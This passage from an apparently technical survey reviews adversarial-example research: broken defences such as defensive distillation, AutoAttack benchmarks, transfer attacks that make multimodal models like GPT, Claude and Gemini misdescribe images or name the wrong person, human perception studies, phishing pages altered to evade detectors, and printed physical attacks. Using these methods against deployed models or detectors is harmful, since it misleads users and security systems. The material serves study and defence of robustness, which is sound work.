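More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The radii are also smaller than they may seem. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one by a single step, which nobody would see, has an L2 size of about 1.5, so a certificate of 0.64 does not cover it.

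A certificate guarantees only that the decision will stay the same. If a detector wrongly passes a malicious image, smoothing can certify that decision as strongly as a correct one.

### What a limit on pixel changes leaves out

Every method in this section needs a rule for which changes count as small, and researchers mostly use the L0, L2 and L∞ measures because they are easy to calculate with. Carlini and Wagner say that none of them perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes most of its values, so a certificate of robustness to small L2 changes may not cover it. Robustness also does not extend far beyond the set of changes that the designer chose. Gilmer and colleagues mention work that found errors just outside the distance for which a network had been trained.

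A limit can also be too large. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes models whose answers stay the same when they should change. In one of its examples, also built on two spheres, the classifier uses only some of the coordinates. An attacker can change the rest until the point belongs on the other sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. This counts as stability under the usual test, but for a face-recognition door it would mean admitting the wrong person.

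Most attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Someone wearing a patterned object changes a few pixels by a large amount, and later sections describe the changes possible in files and network traffic. The invented spam filter from the previous section blocks a message that scores 6 unless its sender adds at least four harmless words. A proof that no three added words can get the message through would be correct, but it wouldn't stop a sender who adds four.

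## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest image changes that would cause misclassification in small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. They also attacked a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters that had been trained on some ten million unlabeled YouTube images.

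On AlexNet, the average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Szegedy and colleagues chose the pictures they published at random, which makes them better evidence than a selection of the most striking failures. In their tests on the digits, calculated changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

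In a 2015 conference paper, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled it a gibbon. They used their one-step method, changing each pixel value by at most 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation alone as a nematode rather than a gibbon, with 8.2% confidence.

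Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method made a network wrong on 87.15% of images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because the digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them easily.

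### How far adversarial images transfer

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves to test whether an image made against one network would fool another. They trained networks A and B, which had different layouts, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layout as A, on the second. The table gives the share of altered test images that each network got wrong.

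| Images altered to fool | Size of change | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.06 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

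With the smallest changes that worked, most images fooled only the network they were made for. A larger change in the same direction often crosses other networks' boundaries too. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 in images made for network A raised the error of network C, which was trained on entirely different images, from 5.9% to 43%. C still classified more than half of the enlarged images correctly.

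Some of the other transfer rates need correcting for the errors a classifier makes on unaltered images. Szegedy and colleagues also tested a simple linear classifier that they had deliberately restricted. It misclassified 21% to 25% of the images made for the neural networks, but it also misclassified 21% of unaltered training images, so those attacks had added almost nothing to its error rate.

Transfer was weaker on larger photographs, at least at first. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) used the smallest changes that caused an error and found relatively little transfer between ImageNet networks compared with earlier work on MNIST. An attacker without access to the target network therefore could not rely on an image made to fool a different one.

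### Defences and the attacks that broke them

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training, which cut an MNIST network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the calculated direction of the perturbations. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

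Images made to fool the original, undefended network fooled their new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images made for the new network itself. This looks odd in hindsight. An attacker who can see the network has more information than one who can't, so a direct attack that does worse is probably a poor attack. OpenAI later reported more generally that examples made for another model often fooled adversarially trained networks when direct attacks failed. This suggested that training had done more to flatten the gradient than to correct the answers.

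Defensive distillation seemed to do much better. The designer trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second on the probabilities the first assigns to each label instead of on the correct labels alone. Its developers hoped this would smooth the second network's responses, and they reported that it cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it stopped the fast gradient sign method as well as the iterative attack used in the original tests.

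In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the attacks had failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Distillation makes the network's raw scores very large before the last step, called softmax, turns them into probabilities. If the score for "seven" leads every other score by 1,000, the probability of any other digit is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer stores as zero. The loss then no longer changes when a pixel changes, so the attack program cannot use it to choose which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before the softmax step, made two other small adjustments to a standard attack, and made the network output the digit they chose on 96.4% of images. On average they changed 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of the 784 in an MNIST image.

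Carlini and Wagner then developed the attacks described in the previous section, which succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. They also defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradient, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. Distillation had made adversarial examples harder to find by one method but had not removed them.

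OpenAI explains this failure, called gradient masking, with a thought experiment. If a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", an attacker can see which small changes to the image make "cat" more likely. If the owner switches it to report only "airplane", small changes usually don't alter the output, so the gradient disappears. The model still mistakes the same images for cats, however, and an attacker can find such images with a substitute model.

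New defences kept relying on the same effect, often by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the ways in which such defences spoil the gradient into three groups:

- Some insert a step that has no usable slope, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The attacker can run the real rounding step to get the answer but ignore it when computing the gradient, because the rounded picture is close to the original.
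- Others add randomness, for instance by resizing the picture by a random amount, so that each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group runs the picture through a long loop of repeated computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker reformulates the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole loop.

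By 2020 researchers knew that they had to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which had been published at leading conferences. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This result is more worrying than the one from 2018, because most of the developers had tried adaptive testing but stopped too early, so carelessness no longer explains the failures.

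### Why old attacks prove little

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The 0.5% attack success rate reported against defensive distillation was correct for the two or three search methods tested, but it greatly underestimated how many images an attacker could alter to fool the model.

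Selection also affects which defences get published. Developers tend to adjust a defence until it withstands the attacks they have, and drop it if it never does. A published defence will therefore withstand those attacks whether or not it is effective against others. The next attacker can study the design first and choose a method that suits it.

A few easy checks can expose a bad test of a defence, although passing them doesn't show that the defence works. An attack that may change every pixel completely should always succeed, since it could replace the picture with another one. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. An attack made directly on the model should also do at least as well as one transferred from another model.

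### A standard test

To make weak testing less common, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One uses the usual training loss, and the other uses a measure based on the gaps between the raw scores, so a defender gains nothing by inflating all the scores, as distillation does. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient.

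AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which stops a developer from choosing a weak attack by mistake or for convenience. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Suppose two of the attacks each fool a model on 40 images out of 100, and 30 of those images are the same. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy would be 60%, but together they fool the model on 50 images, so it is at most 50%. Croce and Hein also found classifiers on which some of the four attacks failed badly, though at least one always worked well.

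RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models. It excludes some kinds of defence that only obstruct gradients. For each model it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated by any method, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The second figure is needed because AutoAttack is a fixed test, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that defences can do well on a known test but fail against attacks tailored to them. The organisers ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and flag results that look unreliable. The leaderboard is most reliable for ordinary networks with adversarial training, because attacks can use their gradients. For unusual designs, an AutoAttack score is only a first check.

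### What the best defences achieve

The best-known contest on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, so the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training reached about 46% robust accuracy at this limit in 2017, measured with their own attack. Later entries use the same basic idea with larger networks and far more images. The figures for 2020 come from *Auto-ART* (2026). Those for 2023 come from a copy of the leaderboard made in about 2024, which Carlini had a language model read in *Initial Query*.

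| CIFAR-10 entry, limit 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023, WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023, a modified WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | about 94% | about 74% |

The last row is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed first in June 2026. Gains have slowed, from about 20 points between 2017 and 2020 to about eight in the next four years. An attacker who knows this model and stays within the limit can still fool it on about a quarter of the pictures. If the attacker can choose among five pictures and the failures are independent, the chance that the attack fails on all five is 0.74⁵, or about 22%.

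On ImageNet, attackers are customarily limited to changing each pixel value by 4/255. The strongest models of 2023 correctly classified nearly 60% of images under attack and about 79% of unaltered photographs. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported about 71% under attack from a very large network trained on more than a billion web images. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has 100 times as many categories but its attackers can change each pixel value by only half as much.

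These gains required far more data and computation. The 50 million synthetic images used in 2023 were a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and another model had to generate them first. Adversarial training is also slow, because each update with a ten-step attack takes eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Testing takes so much computation that "Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword" used only a quarter of the test images, which made its figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

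Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, and the leaderboard makes this loss look smaller than it is. A robust network scoring 93% seems only slightly worse than an ordinary one scoring 95%, but the robust one is usually much bigger and has been trained on far more data. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore looks up the accuracy each robust model's architecture reaches with ordinary training, and also compares the robust model with the best ordinary classifiers.

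A claim from September 2026 would change this account if it holds up. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any adversarial training. The model is randomised, so its developers attacked it with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. The best earlier randomised defence they cite scored 71.29% on this test. As described above, randomness can spoil the gradient, and 20 draws may not be enough to average it out. The record of 2018 and 2020 is a good reason to treat the figure as provisional until someone outside the project has built an attack for this design.

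### Models that take both images and text

Many current systems, including multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, write about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses them to write its answer. Companies keep these encoders secret, but similar ones are public. The usual attack starts with two pictures, a source that people will see and a target that the attacker wants the model to describe. The attacker adjusts the source until several public encoders give it nearly the same numbers as the target, and then sends it to the closed model.

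*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a dog when given a perturbed panda through their ordinary browser pages. These results are illustrations, like the original panda, and so are the screenshots in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025). The perturbations in that paper aim to make the model uncertain about its next word rather than to suggest a particular object. GPT-5 described suburban houses that weren't there, and OpenAI's o3 reported a subway car in a picture that Gemini correctly called noise.

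In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five recent models with their own attack and two earlier ones, as reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). They paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 targets, allowed changes of up to 16/255, and asked each model for a short description of the altered picture. GPT-4o then scored how closely this description matched the same model's description of the target. A score of 0.5 or more, which means roughly that the two share a main subject, counted as a success.

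| Model | Success of the new attack | Success of the better earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Newer models were not always harder to mislead. The attack succeeded less often on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5 (69.6%), and less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash (77.6%). As the right-hand column shows, testing only with earlier attacks can make a model look more resistant than it is. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted those attacks three times in four.

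The success criterion is lenient, and success rates are much lower under a stricter one. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a similarity of at least 0.9. At that threshold, its own attack succeeded on 3.8% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Letting the models reason before answering changed little, with rates of 3.3%, 15.0% and 4.6%. Attackers can thus often make a model describe the wrong kind of thing, but can seldom control the whole description. Which threshold matters depends on the attacker's purpose, because hiding what a picture shows needs much less precision than planting a detailed false scene.

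In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich deliberately used old methods, applying ordinary projected gradient descent to public encoders with a perturbation limit of 8/255 in most tests. They altered photographs of 10 public figures so that each person resembled each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures, and asked four models who was shown. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, counting vague answers as failures. They named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54% (Grok 4.2) of cases. The test left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people.

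In another test they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models with confidence, but the results show that a method from the 2010s still works on 2026 models.

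Zhang and colleagues also report the limits of their attacks. Prominent text in a picture makes the attacks harder, apparently because the models read it, and for pictures of packaging they had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 32/255. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Long answers can reveal an attack by mentioning something that isn't in the picture. Even changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can be visible at high resolution, so the changes to many of these images shouldn't be called "imperceptible".

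Simple filters helped only partly. Jia and colleagues put six defences in front of an earlier group of six commercial models. The attack's average success was 85.5% without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression, 60.5% after a filter that smooths each small neighbourhood of pixels, and 58.7% after the best learned clean-up program. This comparison used only 100 pairs of pictures. On the full thousand, the attack averaged 75.0% without a defence, so the defended figures are probably too high as well. However, the attack was not designed to get past any of these filters, and one that was would presumably lose less.

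### From pixels to cameras and files

In nearly all of these experiments the attacker sets every pixel value directly. This is realistic when someone uploads a picture to a website or a chatbot, and the tests on multimodal models are close to that case. It is less realistic for the panda, because its perturbation is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Saving the image as a PNG could have removed the attack.

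An attacker in front of a camera has still less control. The stranger at the staff entrance can change their face, hat or glasses, but not the wall behind them, and can't brighten 10,000 chosen pixels by one hundredth each. Light, distance, angle and the lens all alter the picture by more than 8/255. A printed pattern has to work despite these changes, and experiments on pixels alone don't measure how often it does. The 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 also doesn't cover a garish pattern on a small part of the image, and a network with 74% robust accuracy could fail against such a pattern every time.

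The results on images are even less of a guide to attacks in which the altered file must still work, as with the PDFs described earlier. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes has no equivalent for a sequence of machine instructions, so a robustness score measured on photographs has no direct meaning for a malware detector.

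## Experiments comparing human and machine vision

An optical illusion is a picture that leads most people to a judgement that measurement would contradict. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. The illusion works at any size, even on people who have measured the lines. OpenAI's description of adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines" suggests that a perturbation affects a neural network in a similar way.

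Perturbations have a different origin, however, because a program calculates each one for a single picture. Their effect can also be fragile. Zhou and Firestone note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that a small rotation or change of scale usually restores the original label for images like the panda. The phrase also leaves open whether the pictures that mislead machines affect people at all.

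### Briefly flashed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial images also fool people. They treated the brain as a black box and relied on transfer, because nobody can compute a gradient for a brain. They calculated perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a filter to each network that blurred the outer parts of the picture much as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and enough to be visible on a screen.

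Thirty-eight people each saw a picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns that cut short their processing of it. They then pressed one of two buttons to label the picture, for instance as "cat" or "dog". The exposure was so short that people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made small effects easier to measure.

People could make more mistakes on altered pictures just because the perturbation makes them harder to recognize. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures with the perturbation flipped upside down, which is just as noisy but no longer lines up with the objects. On two networks that had not been used to compute the perturbations, the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most 1.5%. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. The final paper, *Adversarial Examples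 that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reports a clear difference for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but a borderline one for spiders and snakes.

Another test offered people only wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time. This is the best evidence in the study, because damage to a picture alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

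*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows the size of the effect more clearly. Its first experiment appears to use the same data. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors on the upright version, 13.5% against 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this strong may cover up details that distinguish the two animals, so part of the effect may be ordinary damage to the image.

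Elsayed and colleagues found that the true class of most pictures was still obvious to people who looked for longer. They suggest that extra time lets the brain send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which the networks they attacked could not do. Their result therefore applies mainly to brief glances, and a guard watching a camera feed normally has more time.

### Small changes and unlimited time

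Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Each participant saw two copies of the same photograph with different perturbations and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The class was often unrelated to the photograph. In one example, participants chose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, so recognizing the omelette could not help them answer.

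| Participants | The two copies of the photograph | Choices that matched the networks (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 389 | One made more like its own class, one made less like it | 53% to 55% |
| 396 | One pushed towards another class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 55% to 57% |
| 389 | Each pushed towards a different wrong class | 55% to 57% |

Random guessing would give 50%. People might have chosen the sharper copy in the first experiment and the more distorted one in the second, although a separate check gave evidence against the distortion explanation. The third experiment is the most convincing because people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed, for example from "more like a cat" to "more like a truck".

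The effect was reliable but very small. With the weakest perturbation in the third experiment, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the pictures agreed on 85.3%. If the choices not decided by the perturbation were random, it decided 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. The perturbations influenced forced comparisons, but people still made few mistakes when asked what a single perturbed picture showed, even at 16 brightness steps.

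In a further experiment, 396 people clearly preferred perturbations from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, to those from a convolutional network (Cohen's d = 0.91). The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. This fits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about the class they imitate. People seem to pick up some of this information faintly.

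### Guessing the machine's answer

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) made the meaningless patterns in the Cornell news release mentioned earlier. Some had regular shapes, such as slanting lines that a network classified as a baseball. Others looked like television static, including one that a network classified as an armadillo. Nguyen and colleagues described some of the patterns as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

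In eight online experiments with 1,800 people, Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out how a machine had labelled adversarial images. Most participants had to "think like a machine" and guess its label. Besides Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, the images included altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

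That figure is the share of people who did better than guessing, not how often they agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as average agreement per person.

| What people judged | Number of options | People above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Agreement by guessing |
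| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Regular patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Regular patterns, all labels at once | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, but asked only "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
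| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

In the two experiments with 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two of the 48 patterns counted as above chance. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the machine. None of the 335 participants matched it on even half the patterns. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, such as one that looks like a chainlink fence and was labelled as one.

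Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. One used pictures such as a fluorescent orange curve that a network labelled a volcano with over 99% confidence. People chose the network's label over three random alternatives for 49.8% of such pictures, against 25% by guessing. When the alternatives shared the picture's obvious features, like a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. People were apparently using colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. On static that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was no better than guessing, and no individual picture did reliably better.

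Another test used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. With the harder alternative labels, two networks agreed over 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. An adversarial picture's transfer between networks is therefore poor evidence that it will affect people.

The researchers hand-picked those harder alternatives to be confusing, so the low figures are probably as one-sided as the high ones. Both sets of results fit the view that people can often see why a machine chose a label but rarely choose it unprompted.

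### Pictures that only a machine finds equivalent

The experiments described so far change one picture and test whether the change affects machines and people alike. Metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent, allow the opposite test. For example, two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow are metamers for a person. *MAME* describes a way to search for metamers using feedback from human viewers.

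Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied model metamers, which are different pictures that produce the same response in a model but not in people. Such a model fails to respond to differences that it should, like the two-sphere classifier that used only some of the coordinates. An attacker could exploit this without hiding anything from a human viewer.

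### Where the comparison with illusions holds

Certain perturbations push people and networks in the same direction, which gives some support to the comparison between human and machine vision. But people still see the original object, while the network's answer changes completely.

Zhou and Firestone think a better comparison is with people who see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. Most image classifiers cannot distinguish between looking like a dog and being one, because they have to pick a label from a fixed list. On this view, the network that calls striped lines a baseball may have picked the best available label, with no way to reject them all. This explains the meaningless patterns better than it explains the panda, for which the correct label was on the list.

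Zhou and Firestone also doubt that the panda image shows much about how people recognise objects, since its perturbation may be too faint for the eye to see or the screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation for the difference between people and networks, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people see clearly and ignore.

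### Phishing pages that must fool a detector and a person

A phishing page must get past a detector and then persuade someone to type in a password. Most research on evasion tests only whether the detector fails, but an alteration that also makes the victim suspicious may not help the attacker much.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested both steps. They trained a detector on legitimate and phishing pages that caught 98% of phishing pages with a 4% false alarm rate. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept only those that got past the detector. They also used 28 pages made by real phishers that had got past a commercial detector.

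Two user studies each included 235 people in the United States. Every participant judged screenshots of 15 pages, seven legitimate ones from well-known brands and eight phishing pages imitating such brands. The phishing pages were ordinary in the first study and altered in the second.

| Phishing pages | People who recognised them as phishing |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
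| Small images added at the foot of the page | 53% |
| Password visible as the user types it | 56% |
| Spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Real pages that got past a commercial detector | 63% |

People did better than guessing, despite the 51% figure. They correctly accepted 86% of the legitimate pages, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but tended to trust pages. Only the spelling mistakes and the real phishers' pages made a statistically significant difference. The other three alterations may have had effects too small to detect with 235 people per study.

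People seldom noticed what the attacker had changed. Participants mentioned the spelling in 74% of the explanations that Yuan and colleagues analysed for misspelled pages, but mentioned the background in only 4% of those for pages with a new background. One participant thought a fake Wells Fargo page was real because they had just been checking their own Wells Fargo account. People were slightly worse at judging brands whose sites they visited more often, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to overconfidence.

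Combining the two steps shows how much an alteration helps an attacker. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a link to an unaltered phishing page. The detector blocks 98% of the pages, which leaves 20 people, of whom about 10 would take the page for genuine. If pages with a new background always got through, they would fool about 500 people. Misspelled pages that always got through would fool about 150, still far more than the unaltered pages. Altered pages won't always get through, but misspelled ones would have to get through more than three times as often as pages with a new background to fool more people.

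These numbers are only a rough guide to how real victims would behave. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. But the screenshots left out the web address, which might have revealed that some pages were fake, and someone who judges a page legitimate won't necessarily enter a password.

The earlier user studies that Yuan and colleagues review also have gaps. One asked only how closely altered logos resembled the originals. Another used pages that had evaded part of a real detector, but included no unaltered phishing pages for comparison.

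The comparison with optical illusions is least helpful for phishing pages, because the copied brand persuades the person while the alteration misleads the detector. Even a new background that fills the whole screen can work if the victim doesn't take it as a sign of fraud. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend testing altered pages on people as well as detectors, so that security teams can prioritize the alterations that fool both.

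## Experiments with printed patterns and worn objects

A printed pattern has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle, and despite the effects of the lens. It also has to work with the limited range of colours a printer can mix, and after the camera's software has compressed the picture.

A calculated perturbation can fail if it is even one pixel out of position. Suppose the stranger at the staff entrance shows the door camera the exact pattern that raised the score by 1.0, but stands slightly off, so every change lands one pixel to the left. If the signs of the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, each change falls on a weight with an unrelated sign, and the score typically changes by only about 0.01. If the signs come in blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, nine-tenths of the changes still land in the right block and the rest cancel on average, so the score rises by about 0.9 and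 the door opens. Coarse patterns therefore tend to work better through a camera than fine ones.

### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested how printing affects ordinary adversarial images. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 network, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software then used markers in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the individual pictures.

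They compared three attacks. The one-step method and its repeated form, described earlier, push the picture away from its correct label. The "least likely" method takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for that picture. The table shows how often the network was right when each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a lower figure means a better attack. Each row uses 102 randomly chosen pictures, except in the last column, which uses pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing.

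| Attack | Altered files | Photos of unaltered prints | Photos of altered prints | Photos of altered prints, selected pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

The attack that was nearly perfect on files was the least effective when printed and photographed, and lowered the network's accuracy by only 11 percentage points. The crude one-step attack lost almost none of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Selecting the network's most confident mistakes helped the one-step attack but hurt the others, which they had not expected. Ranking attacks by their success on files can therefore give the wrong order for use against a camera.

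They also altered the files directly to see which part of the process undoes the attacks. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and repeated-step attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the repeated-step attacks. This fits the door camera example, since a uniform change in brightness leaves the pattern's shape intact, while blur averages neighbouring pixels.

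The conditions favored the attack because the phone faced the page and software corrected the perspective before the network received the picture. However, Kurakin and colleagues did not try to prepare their images for the camera, so they treat their results as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### Designing for many views

A better-prepared attacker includes the camera in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) described a general way to do this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of lowering the loss for a single picture, the attacker lowers its average over many simulated views:

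minimise over δ: E over v in V of L(θ, v(x + δ), y′)

y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, V is the collection of views, and v is one of them, such as "rotate by 12 degrees, shrink by a third, darken slightly and add noise". At each step, the program draws some views at random, computes the gradient through each one, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. A change that helps in one view but hurts in another cancels out in the average, so the program keeps only changes that help in most views.

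Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface coloured to make Inception v3 label it a rifle. Out of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, the network labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other incorrect object, and two as a turtle.

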